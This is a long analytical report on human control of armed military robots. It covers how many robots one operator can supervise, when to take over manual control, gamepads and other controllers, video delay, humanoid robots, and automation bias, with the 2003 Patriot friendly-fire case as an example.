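For the squad's robots, an average wait of ten seconds lowers the fan-out from 5 to 4, the number of robots the operator has. An average wait of 30 seconds lowers it to 3.

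Cummings and Mitchell measured such waits in an experiment with 12 people, nine of them officers or trainee officers. Each person supervised four simulated drones that were attacking enemy air defences, in two 30-minute sessions. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves, but the participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened, 7 times in the easier session and 13 times in the harder one. The least automated of the four software versions gave people a table of times and targets. In the most automated, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the person vetoed within 30 seconds, which is close to how the squad's field robot works.

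Drones waited 35 seconds on average when they had to queue, and 264 seconds when the participant had failed to notice that they needed help. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so these numbers don't carry over directly to a real squad. A more useful measure is the share of waiting time due to unnoticed problems, which was 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

Including the waits lowered the predicted number of drones per person in the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on the version. The version with the veto lost the least, 36%. A loss of that size would reduce the squad's fan-out from 5 to about 3. The version in which the computer predicted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule did worst. People using it kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the drones.

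Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, the result suggests that the army should worry more about whether the operator knows there is a queue than about how quickly they work through it. A loud, specific alert might help the squad more than faster controls.

### What happened when people supervised several robots

The US Army Research Laboratory ran some of the most relevant experiments on ground robots. *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010) reports one in which 30 people from the Orlando area searched a simulated town for ten armed insurgents and ten roadside bombs. Everyone did this once with four robots and once with eight. The robots followed planned routes, and six times during each search something happened that required a new route. Half the participants had to notice this and plan the new route themselves. The other half had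 help from RoboLeader, a program that proposed a new route for them to accept or change.

People found fewer targets with eight robots than with four. Without RoboLeader, they detected an average of 6.7 of the ten insurgents with four robots and 5.0 with eight. For bombs, the averages were 8.3 and 7.3. People also knew less about what was going on when they had eight robots. Their average score on five questions about the mission fell from 2.3 to 1.3, and they reported a higher workload.

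RoboLeader cut the average mission time by about 13%, from 23.8 minutes to 20.7, but didn't significantly improve detection. People who used it also enlarged the robots' camera images less often, which the researchers interpreted as complacency. In a follow-up, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2011) found that people reported a significantly higher workload when working manually than when using RoboLeader.

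The experiments probably understate how much attention full manual control takes, because participants planned routes rather than driving the robots along them. The participants also sat in safety and didn't have to decide whether to shoot anyone. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier review that found the benefit of extra robots levelled off somewhere between four and more than nine, depending on how autonomous the robots were and how demanding the surroundings were. So four robots per operator is a reasonable number to test, but eight looks like too many for a task where people have to find targets themselves.

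A much larger number comes from OFFSET, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!", based on a field exercise in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. One person at a time commanded a mixed swarm of small drones and ground vehicles through a mock town. On the main test days the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones. The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, and 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates were above the threshold for overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours.

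This was possible because the commander rarely dealt with individual vehicles. The commander ordered a tactic, such as surveying the outside of a building, and software chose suitable vehicles nearby and instructed them. The commander could order one vehicle to stop or return to the launch area, but did not steer it by hand. The exercise is therefore good evidence that one person can give broad orders and stop commands to a large swarm, but it provides almost no information about manual control.

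The workload figures also need some caution. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. The virtual-reality headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from a model instead of measuring visual workload, even though the commanders' task involved looking at a display. The enemies and civilians in the town were printed tags that a camera could easily identify, so nobody had to judge whether someone was carrying a stretcher or a launcher. In The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams called the work a first step rather than a final solution, though she was talking about delivery drones.

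At the other extreme is Wingman, an American programme to put a machine gun on a Humvee that could drive itself. A U.S. Army article from about early 2018 describes a crew of five who controlled one armed robot from a second Humvee. At least one of them presumably drove the second Humvee, and a test programme needs more staff than a finished weapon, so an army would eventually need fewer people. But a soldier made the decision to fire, and a deputy chief of the programme thought it might take until 2035 before one soldier could manage several vehicles in combat.

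Researchers in 2026 still use fan-out and still find that more robots can make people less aware of what is happening. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on controlling fleets of drones, attributes this to displays that split information between camera feeds, status panels and flat maps. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied changes in the number of robots. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished from each clip, and people had to report its colour. Changes of two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but people still felt a higher workload after a small decrease. Accuracy fell when the number jumped by eight.

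Spotting a missing dot isn't much like supervising armed robots, but the result is still a reason not to rely on one operator suddenly taking over a wounded operator's robots. It would be sensible to have some of those robots stop or hold their fire first.

Civilian robots can now go much longer without help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses measurements from single robots learning to handle objects to estimate how much of one person's time ten robots would take up. In one task, a robot needed 21 seconds of help in about 41 minutes, so ten would take up 8.5% of the person's time. Ten robots on the most demanding task would take up 30.8%. According to the paper, these averages put no limit on how many robots may need help at once or how long they might wait, and one solution is to pause a robot until someone can help it. Pausing works well in a laboratory, but an armed robot that pauses at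 a footbridge may let the enemy cross.

*HELP* (2026) describes a division of labour that might suit soldiers better. Two people supervise twelve robots. One sits with a virtual-reality headset and takes over whichever robot needs it. The other walks among the robots, watches them work and can press a key to refer any of them to the first person. Because the second person keeps watching, a takeover doesn't leave the other eleven robots unsupervised. A squad could copy this with one soldier driving and another handling the alerts, although neither could safely walk among robots with machine guns.

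### A soldier looking at a screen

The rest of the squad also relies on the operator, who like any infantry soldier is normally expected to notice movement nearby, warn others and shoot if necessary. Chen and colleagues list local security, meaning protection of the immediate area, among the jobs a soldier may have to do while steering a robot. Their participants had no such job, so the on-screen work alone caused the drop in performance with eight robots.

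A display can largely cut a commander off from the vehicles, as happened in OFFSET. The commanders wore a headset in a closed room on the second floor, where they couldn't see any of their vehicles. They could hear the drones take off but not the ground vehicles moving. Other team members served as safety spotters outside and kept in touch by walkie-talkie, and the person running the study passed messages to the commander. So one person commanded the swarm, but several others kept it running and watched for danger.

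Civilian remote operators have the same narrow view for long periods. *Attune* (2026), which covers people who monitor machines such as delivery robots, describes operators immersed in camera feeds and warns that poor interfaces draw their attention to the wrong things. These operators work in safe offices, so the worst result of misplaced attention is usually trouble for the robot. A military operator in a cellar 500 metres behind the robots could fail to notice an enemy soldier at the door.

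The squad can deal with this by giving the operator a guard, who could watch the cellar steps, listen to the squad's radio and touch the operator's shoulder if they need to move. But the squad has only nine soldiers, so an operator and a guard leave seven for everything else, and a second operator leaves six. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the robots replace. If four robots do the work of four sentries, the squad gains even though it needs a guard, but a squad with only one robot would probably be better off without the robot.

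An army might reduce the attention manual control takes by letting the operator glance at a small display instead of wearing a headset, though the operator would then see less of the robot's surroundings. It might also move the operator to a headquarters far from the fighting, as Ukraine does with some of its robots. The operator then needs no guard in the cellar, but depends on a longer communications link and can't hear what the squad hears.

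Stuart Young, a researcher at the Army Research Laboratory, argued that making the robots more autonomous would free the most attention (Vergun, 2017, *Like Soldiers, Army robots will one day follow commander intent*). He expected soldiers to be too busy fighting to run robots with dedicated controllers. If he is right, soldiers will have the least time for manual control during a firefight, which is also when the software is most likely to face a situation nobody planned for.

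### When a takeover is worth its cost

Since every takeover costs something, an operator shouldn't take over whenever they could do slightly better than the software. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, propose a rule for when the human should step in. It has three ingredients:

- The **gain** is how much better the rest of the task should go with the human in control than with the software in control.
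- The **switching cost** covers the mental effort of taking over, the attention it pulls away from other things and the risk in the handover itself.
- The **override probability** is the chance that the human's takeover actually happens when the robot hasn't asked for one.

In their model, a human who tries to take over pays the switching cost either way but gets the gain only if the takeover happens. The attempt is worthwhile if the probability times the gain is at least as large as the cost. Dividing both sides by the probability gives the rule:

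take over if gain ≥ switching cost / override probability

Suppose the switching cost is 2, in whatever units the army uses to compare outcomes. If the override probability is 0.8, the gain has to be at least 2 / 0.8 = 2.5. If the probability is 0.2, the gain has to be at least 2 / 0.2 = 10. Freeing a robot from mud might be worth 4, so the operator should try it only in the first case. Preventing an attack on a stretcher party might be worth 100 or far more, so the operator should try it in both cases, and even if the chance of success were one in fifty.

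The penalty for switching should also depend on what the other robots are doing. If the footbridge robot is waiting for permission to fire at soldiers who are crossing, the penalty for driving the junction robot might rise from 2 to 8. The required gain would then be 10 if the probability is 0.8 and 40 if it is 0.2. Manual control therefore has a penalty even when the robot allows it.

The override probability is harder to apply. Banik and Hovakimyan use it mostly for a person's tendency to intervene, which may be low because the person is tired or trusts the software too much. That tendency is no help to an operator who has already decided to take over and needs to know how likely their command is to reach the robot in time. When the probability has its original meaning, the rule is more useful to a designer deciding how far to rely on the operator. If people rarely intervene, Banik and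 Hovakimyan recommend alerting them or making it easier to take over. A designer could also have the robot ask for help, because in the model a takeover is certain when the human accepts such a request.

The evidence for the rule is limited so far. In the paper's main test, a simulated quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, had to descend to a target height in three seconds. Another piece of control software stood in for the human, and Banik and Hovakimyan picked the override probabilities by hand: 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during most of the descent and 0.4 at the end. They cover richer scenarios, including navigation in two dimensions and remote steering, in a separate technical report. They leave calibrating the probabilities on people to future work.

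In 1,000 simulated runs of the quadrotor's descent, the paper's rule had an average total cost of 40.5. That was 6% lower than leaving the simulated human in control throughout (43.2) and 11% lower than leaving the autonomous software in control (45.6). The paper's conclusion gives improvements of 35% and 47%, which don't match its results. The worst method, at 55.3, was to call in the human whenever the drone was too far from its target and hand back control when it got closer. In this simulation, switching at the wrong moments was worse than never switching. Armies could plausibly have the same problem, but the simulation doesn't show that they would, because controlling a drone's height for three seconds has little in common with deciding whether to shoot someone.

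An army also can't calculate the gain in the middle of an attack, but it could use the rule beforehand to sort situations into those where the operator should always take over, such as when civilians may be in front of an armed robot, and those where the robot can wait. Soldiers could learn a short list of these situations in training.

### Having manual control and using it

A manual mode that nobody uses takes almost none of the operator's attention. The squad's four robots need 80% of the operator's time with or without it. An army can therefore require a manual mode on every robot without changing how many robots each operator supervises, as long as it doesn't expect operators to use the mode much.

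One operator can drive only one robot at a time, so a promise that soldiers can take over "at any time" can be true of each robot separately without being true of all four together. If people appear at the junction and the footbridge in the same minute, one robot will have no driver, however good its controls are. A robot that nobody has time to drive needs another safeguard, such as a gun that stays locked until a person approves the attack.

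Some operators will use manual control too much. An operator who distrusts the robots may look at each one after 60 seconds instead of 120. The fan-out then falls from 5 to 3, and four robots would need 133% of the operator's time, so the operator would neglect some of them while giving others too much attention. Training might help if it shows soldiers which mistakes the robots really make, but an operator who has good reason to distrust a robot should supervise fewer robots.

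The contract should therefore cover how soldiers will use manual control as well as which robots have it. It should specify how many robots one operator may have to drive at once, for how many minutes an hour, and what the other robots do meanwhile. With these illustrative numbers, an operator who stays below the 70% limit could supervise three robots and drive one of them for about seven minutes an hour. To keep all four robots, the squad would need a second trained operator or robots that need less attention.

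## Choosing a controller that a soldier can use under fire

The squad's operator could steer the robot with a gamepad, the two-handed controller with thumbsticks that comes with a games console. Gamepads cost very little, and most young soldiers have played video games, so using one saves money and some hours of training. It is less clear that a gamepad reduces the other demands of manual control, because the operator still has to shoot using a delayed picture and work out what is happening behind the robot.

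### Gamepads on submarines

The usual evidence for gamepads comes from the US Navy. On its Virginia-class submarines, cameras on a mast replace the periscope, and sailors used to turn them with a custom joystick. The Daily World's *Navy’s most advanced submarines will soon be using Xbox controllers* puts the cost of the handgrip and its control panel at about $38,000, while the Xbox controller that can replace them costs less than $30. The arms company Lockheed Martin tested the gamepad with sailors in its lab and said they worked out how to use it within minutes. The joystick had needed hours of training. Sailors also found the joystick clunky and heavy (World Economic Forum, 2018). The Navy then fitted gamepads to later submarines of the class, according to BGR's *Why Some U.S. Navy Submarines Use Xbox Controllers To Operate High-Tech Periscopes*.

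The Navy could buy more than 1,200 gamepads for the price of one joystick and panel. Having spares might matter more to a squad than saving money. If the operator drops and breaks a gamepad, another soldier can pull a second one out of a bag.

But the sailors only use the gamepad to point a camera, not to steer the submarine or fire torpedoes, and they sit in a dry room where nobody is shooting at them. The training times also come from a contractor, and only measure how long people took to learn the buttons. The squad's operator also has to learn how the robot behaves on a muddy slope, how far the gun can turn, and what a stretcher looks like through a thermal camera, and a familiar gamepad doesn't speed up any of that.

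Engineers who like gamepads don't use them for everything. In 2008, researchers adapted several game controllers for DARPA's Crusher, a seven-ton unmanned vehicle. One researcher told Stars and Stripes (2008) that "all of the soldiers know how to use one", but the crew drove the Crusher with a racing-game controller that had a steering wheel.

### The controller soldiers like and the one they shoot best with

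Cheng (2025), in *Warfighter Systems Integration of Robotic Combat Vehicle Controllers*, reports a US Army trial that is more relevant to armed robots. Twenty soldiers, nearly all enlisted infantry and on average just under 24 years old, tried eight controllers at simulated crew stations. They used seven to drive a robotic vehicle through an obstacle course, and five to hit 20 stationary targets that appeared one at a time at different distances.

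Cheng labels the controllers only C1 to C8, so the results say nothing for or against gamepads in particular. They do show that the choice of controller matters:

- Soldiers finished the driving course faster with C3 and C5 than with C4.
- They had fewer collisions with C3 and C7 than with C1 and C4.
- They hit all the targets sooner with C3 than with C8, but the number of rounds they fired did not differ significantly between any of the controllers.

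The soldiers in Cheng's study ranked C8 above C3 for gunnery, even though they had shot faster with C3. The difference in speed may be fairly weak evidence, because for this measure Cheng marks differences at p < 0.09 as well as at the usual p < 0.05. Still, an army that buys whichever controller soldiers call intuitive could end up with one that makes them slower, so it should measure their shooting as well as ask for their opinions.

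The trial also left out most of what makes fighting hard. Cheng recommends follow-up studies with tired soldiers, more realistic targets and sensory conflict, a mismatch between the movement an operator sees and the movement they feel. Steering a robot from the back of a moving truck would cause this mismatch. The squad's operator in a cellar would avoid it but might be cold, frightened and short of sleep.

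Soldiers on foot also have to carry the controller. In an Army Research Laboratory study, *Scalability of robotic controllers* (Pettitt, Redden and Carstens, 2008), 15 soldiers drove a PackBot, a small tracked robot, with three controllers. Controller A was the largest, and each of its controls had a single function. Controller B had a similar number of single-function controls in a smaller case. Controller C had the fewest controls, and each had several functions. The soldiers judged how intuitive the controllers looked before any training, then drove a course with each one and rated their workload.

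A device like C can be smaller than one like A, but the soldier has to remember what each control currently does. If the same thumbstick turns the tracks in one mode and the gun in another, an operator who tries to reverse in a hurry may swing a machine gun towards the rest of the squad. It would be safer to give the gun its own stick and trigger, even though this makes the controller slightly bigger.

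There is a similar conflict between giving each machine its best controller and using one controller for all of them. An official from the US Army's Maneuver Center told DefenseScoop that the Army didn't want soldiers to carry five controllers with five batteries and go through five kinds of training. In a squad of nine, that is a strong argument for sharing one controller. One decent controller for everything is probably better than a steering wheel for the robot and a joystick for the gun.

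### Consoles, tablets, headsets and speech

Ukrainian soldiers have gone beyond gamepads and used a whole games console. Task & Purpose (2023) reported that a Ukrainian news outlet had posted photos and videos that April of soldiers operating a machine-gun turret called Sabre with a Steam Deck, a handheld console with a built-in screen. According to GamingOnLinux's *Using a Steam Deck to control a Ukrainian automatic turret* (2023), the operator could be up to 500 metres from the gun, the same distance as between the cellar and the squad's robots. Rock Paper Shotgun's *The Ukrainian armed forces are reportedly using Steam Decks* later described a turret called ShaBlya, apparently the same system, that Ukraine had approved for mass production. SteamDeckHQ, a fan site, describes the console being used with a Roboneers gun turret mounted on a ground robot.

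These reports are good evidence that an operator can aim and fire a real gun with a consumer console. They don't include hit rates or training times, so they don't show how well this works. The Sabre can also stay in one place, in which case its operator doesn't have to drive.

A virtual-reality headset with motion tracking lets the operator see through the robot's cameras and control its arms and hands by moving their own. This is a natural way to pick something up or open a door. It is much less useful for a robot on tracks with a mounted gun, which has no arms to control. The headset also blocks the operator's view of the cellar.

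In *Scaling Robotic Displays*, an older Army study, officer candidates at Fort Benning, Georgia, controlled a robot during an exercise on foot, using either a handheld display or one mounted on the helmet. They did better with the handheld display. A newer helmet display might do better than the one tested, but a soldier can look up from a handheld screen at any moment.

Speech is the only method that leaves both hands and both eyes free. Pettitt, Redden and Carstens evaluated it in a second study (Pettitt and colleagues, 2009). It suits orders such as "stop" or "go to the footbridge", but it is bad for steering because constant small corrections are hard to give in words. Gunfire may drown out the operator's voice, and talking may give away a hidden position. Software could also mistake "hold fire" for "fire". An army could sensibly let robots accept spoken commands to stop, since stopping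 by mistake usually does little harm, but not spoken orders to shoot.

The table compares the options for the squad. The entries are rough judgments, and the weights are those of typical consumer models.

| Device | Learning the controls | Precision | Weight | Thick gloves | Hands and eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamepad and separate screen | Minutes for people who play games | Good for driving and aiming | 0.3 kg plus the screen | Sticks work, small buttons are awkward | Both hands busy, eyes can look up |
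| Handheld console | Minutes for people who play games | Good, but the screen is small | 0.7 kg | Sticks work, small buttons are awkward | Both hands busy, eyes can look up |
| Tablet | Minutes | Good for choosing a point on a map, poor for aiming a moving gun | 0.5 to 1 kg | Poor unless the gloves suit touchscreens | One hand can be free, eyes can look up |
| Headset with hand tracking | Longer, with calibration before use | Good for robot arms, poor for driving | 0.5 kg on the head | Doubtful, since cameras may misread a gloved hand | Both hands busy, eyes covered |
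| Speech | Minutes for a short list of orders | Poor for steering and aiming | Almost nothing beyond the radio headset | No effect | Both free |

A gamepad or a handheld console looks best for controlling the squad's robots. A soldier who dives to the ground while holding either one may push a stick or pull a trigger by accident, so both need a separate switch that the operator must hold down for the robot to move or shoot.

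### How a delayed picture spoils steering and aiming

The operator sees the junction slightly late, because the camera, radio and screen each take time to process the picture. Commands then take time to travel back. Robert Testa, who led technical work on remote weapons at the US Army's Picatinny Arsenal, discussed the problem in *Killer Robots - Army Studies Challenges of Remote Lethality*, an article that followed the Army's gunnery tests of an unmanned vehicle in November 2013. His team wanted to keep the video delay below 250 milliseconds. He said that at about that point, people start to notice the aiming mark on the screen lagging behind the joystick.

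In a quarter of a second, a robot driving at 2 metres per second travels half a metre, and its camera, turning at 30 degrees per second, swings 7.5 degrees. A person walking in front of it at 1.5 metres per second moves almost 40 centimetres, and a gun firing ten rounds a second, the rate Testa mentions, fires two or three rounds.

| Delay | Distance the robot drives | Angle the camera turns | Distance the person walks | Rounds the gun fires |
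|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.2 m | 3° | 0.15 m | 1 |
| 0.25 seconds | 0.5 m | 7.5° | 0.4 m | 2 or 3 |
| 0.5 seconds | 1 m | 15° | 0.75 m | 5 |
| 1 second | 2 m | 30° | 1.5 m | 10 |

Delay makes operators overshoot when they aim. The operator swings the camera towards a target and lets go of the stick when the target reaches the middle of the screen. With a delay of a quarter of a second, the camera has already turned 7.5 degrees too far, an error of 13 metres at a range of 100 metres. The operator swings back and overshoots again. The simplest remedy is to turn slowly, or to turn a little and wait for the picture to catch up, but that takes time that an operator under fire may not have.

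Delay is most dangerous once the gun is firing. If a child runs into view, the operator sees the child a quarter of a second late and needs perhaps another quarter of a second to let go of the trigger. The gun fires about five more rounds in that half-second, plus any it fires while the command travels back to the robot.

Aerial drones can operate with longer delays. Testa pointed out that a Predator crew on the other side of the world has a fairly large satellite delay but fires a single missile that guides itself. The operator of a machine gun on the ground has less room for error because the gun fires unguided bullets among obstacles and people.

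Testa's 250 milliseconds was a design target, and he didn't say how much worse people shoot at that delay than at 100 or 500. An army would need to measure this on its own robots, with moving targets, and write a maximum delay into the contract. The maximum should cover the whole path from camera to screen and from trigger to gun, because otherwise a manufacturer could quote only the radio delay.

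Software can do the part of aiming that delay makes difficult. The operator might mark a person on the screen, and the robot could keep the gun on that person while the operator decides whether to fire. This is probably more accurate than aiming by hand, though the software may switch to the wrong person if two people cross. It also isn't strictly manual control, since the operator isn't aiming. An army that insists on fully manual aiming may fire more stray bullets.

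### Why nobody steers a humanoid's legs by hand

A thumbstick can drive a tracked robot's motors directly, so pushing it forward turns both tracks. A humanoid has no such direct link between stick and motors, because some 20 motors move its body and they all have to work together to keep it upright.

It also falls too quickly for a remote person to catch it. Treat a standing humanoid as a weight on top of a stick 0.9 metres long, which starts to topple from rest:

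lean after t seconds = starting lean × cosh(t / τ), where τ = √(stick length / gravity) = √(0.9 / 9.8) ≈ 0.3 seconds

Because the function cosh grows slowly at first and then roughly exponentially, a lean of 2 degrees becomes about 5 degrees after half a second and more than 25 degrees after one second. If the video delay is a quarter of a second and the operator's reaction time is about the same, the operator would only start to respond when the lean reached 5 degrees. Software on the robot therefore has to keep it balanced by making corrections many times a second. The operator sends a request such as "walk forward slowly", and the software decides where to put the feet.

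The arms are easier to control because the robot doesn't usually fall over if they move a little late. At a Singapore technology event in May 2025, an engineer wore an exoskeleton, a frame that measures the wearer's movements, and a humanoid copied those movements (Chew, 2025, *HTXplains*). Foundation, the San Francisco company that makes the Phantom humanoid, lets visitors steer its robot with a virtual-reality headset and hand tracking. The journalist Jesse Orrall tried this and published a video of the robot punching, walking and falling over. Hamamoto's *Phantom on the Field* describes a similar demonstration, in which the operator first calibrates the system to their hand and body movements.

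Foundation has described who is in charge of Phantom in two different ways. The company says in GlobalSpec's *Humanoid robot soldier brings Star Wars-style sci-fi to the battlefield* (2025) that people will operate the robot and decide whether it fires, while AI handles tasks such as following a path and calculating trajectories. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, says in Sacra's *Human Intervention Powers Humanoid Autonomy* that in factories the robot works alone most of the time, and a remote person steps in when its software makes a wrong prediction. Both arrangements involve a person with a headset, but only the first has that person in control before something goes wrong, so an army buying Phantoms should ask Foundation which arrangement it would get.

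The Independent (Uganda)'s *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), which reprints a report from TIME magazine, says that Foundation intends a human to approve any firing, but the robot's design may make this hard to do safely. Pathak told Koetsier, in *Terminator?*, that the fingers of Phantom's current hand could only open and close together. Soldiers learn to keep the index finger off the trigger until they mean to fire, and that hand can't do this with an ordinary rifle, however careful the operator is. Foundation was working on a new hand that would move more like a human one.

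The legs also complicate the stop command. A humanoid may collapse when it loses power, whereas a tracked robot stays where it is. Phantom, which weighs about 80 kilograms, crashed to the floor more than once while TIME's reporters were visiting. A humanoid needs a stop command that makes it crouch before its motors switch off, and a separate way to lock its weapon immediately.

There is little sign that soldiers will face these problems soon. In late 2025, Pathak told Koetsier that Foundation had a decent chance of making 10,000 robots in 2026. Tangermann (2026) reports in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* that the company had rolled out around ten by September 2026, and thought Phantom far from ready to hold a gun on its own. The company expected to start testing weapons on Phantom as early as 2027 (Politis, 2026, *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*).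 It also says it is in talks to supply up to 1,000 humanoids for operations in Hamas tunnels, but Israel has not confirmed this and nobody has signed a contract (Even Chen, 2026, *Trump's son, the IDF and 1,000 robots for Hamas tunnels*). Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) reports that federal records and experts call into question the company's claims about deployments and Pentagon contracts.

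### What a familiar controller doesn't tell the operator

People who doubt that gamepads solve the problem mostly accept that they are easy to learn, but object that knowing which button to press doesn't tell a soldier what is happening around the robot. Video games usually help players keep track of their surroundings, for example by showing the character from behind, adding a map in the corner and playing footsteps from the correct side. The squad's operator has one camera view and can't feel whether the robot is tilting, slipping or pushing against a wall.

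The difficulty is worst just after a takeover, when the operator has been looking at another robot. Small devices make it worse. Rudnick, Pettitt and colleagues (2009) tested map displays with soldiers who steered a TALON robot. One was a 6.5-inch screen with the driving view above the map, and another was a 3.5-inch screen that required the soldier to switch between the two. The smaller device is lighter, but its user can't see the map while watching the driving view.

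Designers could give the operator better feedback. Several cameras could provide a view from above the robot, as many cars do for parking, and microphones could pick up voices or a vehicle out of sight. The gamepad could vibrate when the tracks slip. Ukrainian operators already use aerial drones to see what a ground robot can't. All of this helps with driving, but it gives the operator more to monitor, and none of it identifies the object that the two people at the junction are carrying.

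Designers can also share control between the operator and the software. The operator chooses where the robot goes, and the software steers it around ditches. The software could also keep the gun from pointing at the squad's own soldiers. Sharing control this way takes less of the operator's attention and makes mistakes with the stick less dangerous.

The software could block something the operator has good reason to do. If it mistakes a hedge for a wall and won't drive through it, the operator can't move the robot out of an ambulance's way. The operator should be able to overrule the software on movement, perhaps with a second button. Letting the software refuse to fire is more reasonable, because the operator can usually try again after a wrong refusal but can't take back a wrong shot. An infantryman with an enemy ten metres away might not have time to try again, however.

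Better displays and shared control make manual control easier but more expensive, because they need more cameras, radio capacity and testing than a $30 gamepad. Staffing may be the largest cost. When American soldiers tested early robotic combat vehicles in 2024, one unit decided it needed three control vehicles for every two robots, one more than the Army had expected (Breaking Defense, 2024, *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required*).

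The army in the example could test its controller with a fairly simple trial. With recorded gunfire playing loudly, soldiers in winter gloves would sprint to the cellar and take over a robot they had not been watching. Some of the people in front of the robot would carry launchers and others stretchers. The testers would count wrong shots, missed threats and collisions, then repeat the trial with a different controller. If the cheap gamepad does as well as an expensive console, the army should buy the gamepad and spend the savings on cameras.

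### Whether game-like controls make killing casual

Some critics dislike gamepads because they make the job too easy. TIME's report describes a fear that distance turns people into "data points" and makes killing sterile, much like a video game. Commanders and operators might then accept more deaths than they would if they stood in front of the people they were shooting.

American drone crews have killed people through screens since 2001, and their experiences differ on whether this makes killing casual. Some former operators have said that distance made it easy to stop thinking of targets as people. Others have suffered post-traumatic stress after watching their targets closely, sometimes for days, and then seeing them die. These accounts can't isolate the effect of the controller, because the crews would have had the same distance, long shifts and picture on the screen with any joystick.

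The objection is weak as an argument against gamepads mainly because an operator with a $38,000 custom joystick would sit in the same cellar and see the same grainy figures. It doesn't support robots that fire by themselves either, since nobody has to look at their targets.

Distance may make some operators more careful. Mike LeBlanc, a Marine veteran who co-founded the robot company Foundation, argues that humanoid soldiers would reduce war crimes caused by stress. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but the argument also applies to people who steer robots. A soldier facing two figures with a long object at night may shoot because waiting could be fatal. Unless the robot is protecting other soldiers, an operator 500 metres away risks only the robot and can look again. In January 2026, three wounded Russian soldiers surrendered to an armed Ukrainian ground robot. Accepting a surrender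 is easier when the people surrendering can't hurt you, but one incident isn't enough to show how operators usually behave.

An army can avoid making the work more like a game than necessary. It could leave kill counts and scores off the display, and use a trigger that feels different from the button that moves the camera. It could also keep the video on after an attack so the operator sees who was hit. That might discourage careless shooting, but it would also show operators more of the kind of footage that has harmed some drone crews.

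## Checking whether a soldier can take over in time

A soldier with a good controller can still take over too late, because they must first notice the robot's warning, work out what is happening and decide whether to interfere. People who have only been watching a machine are slow at all of this, a difficulty engineers call the out-of-the-loop problem. The Patriot missile system is probably the best-documented military example. Its crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, although they had the power to stop the attacks.

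### Why watching a machine is poor preparation for running it

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) uses examples from industrial plants and aircraft to explain the problem. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to handle whatever they couldn't automate, which is usually the hardest part.

That person also starts with very little information. Operators of manually run plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the process was doing. The squad's operator may have to switch from the field robot to the junction robot in seconds. They would then have to judge the two people with the long object from one picture, without knowing that the same pair walked the other way an hour earlier with an empty stretcher.

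Telling operators to pay closer attention doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making them keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring. The squad's robots have an alarm that announces every attack, but it sounds the same whether the robot has found a launcher or a stretcher, so the operator knows when to look but not whether the software is wrong.

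Operators also lose skill without practice. An experienced plant operator makes a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who spends months monitoring becomes an inexperienced one, and then has to take over when something unusual is happening. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe a possible case, the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the crew stalled the aircraft without recognising the stall, even though a stall alarm sounded. The crash raised concerns that automation had eroded pilots' skills, although other cockpit warnings also overwhelmed the crew.

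Automation bias can affect an operator who is awake, skilled and looking at the right screen. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine. The squad's operator would make an error of omission by ignoring a real attacker whom the footbridge robot had missed, and an error of commission by approving an attack on the stretcher party because the screen displayed "launcher".

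Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. The squad's operator could drive each robot for a few minutes at the start of a watch. The squad would have little attention to spare for this, but the operator needs the practice more as the robots improve, because someone who hardly ever has to intervene gets almost no other practice.

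### How Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft

Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts the attack, and the crew can still abort a missile in flight. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in much more crowded air, where it is easier to confuse one object with another. Hawley says the automatic mode gave operators few ways to influence an attack other than stopping it.

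Before dawn on March 23, 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado at about 18,000 feet as it descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and the navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the British inquiry. The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming directly towards them. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself as a friend and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they launched.

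FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The day before, the same installation had successfully engaged a real Iraqi missile, which must have made the computer seem more trustworthy.

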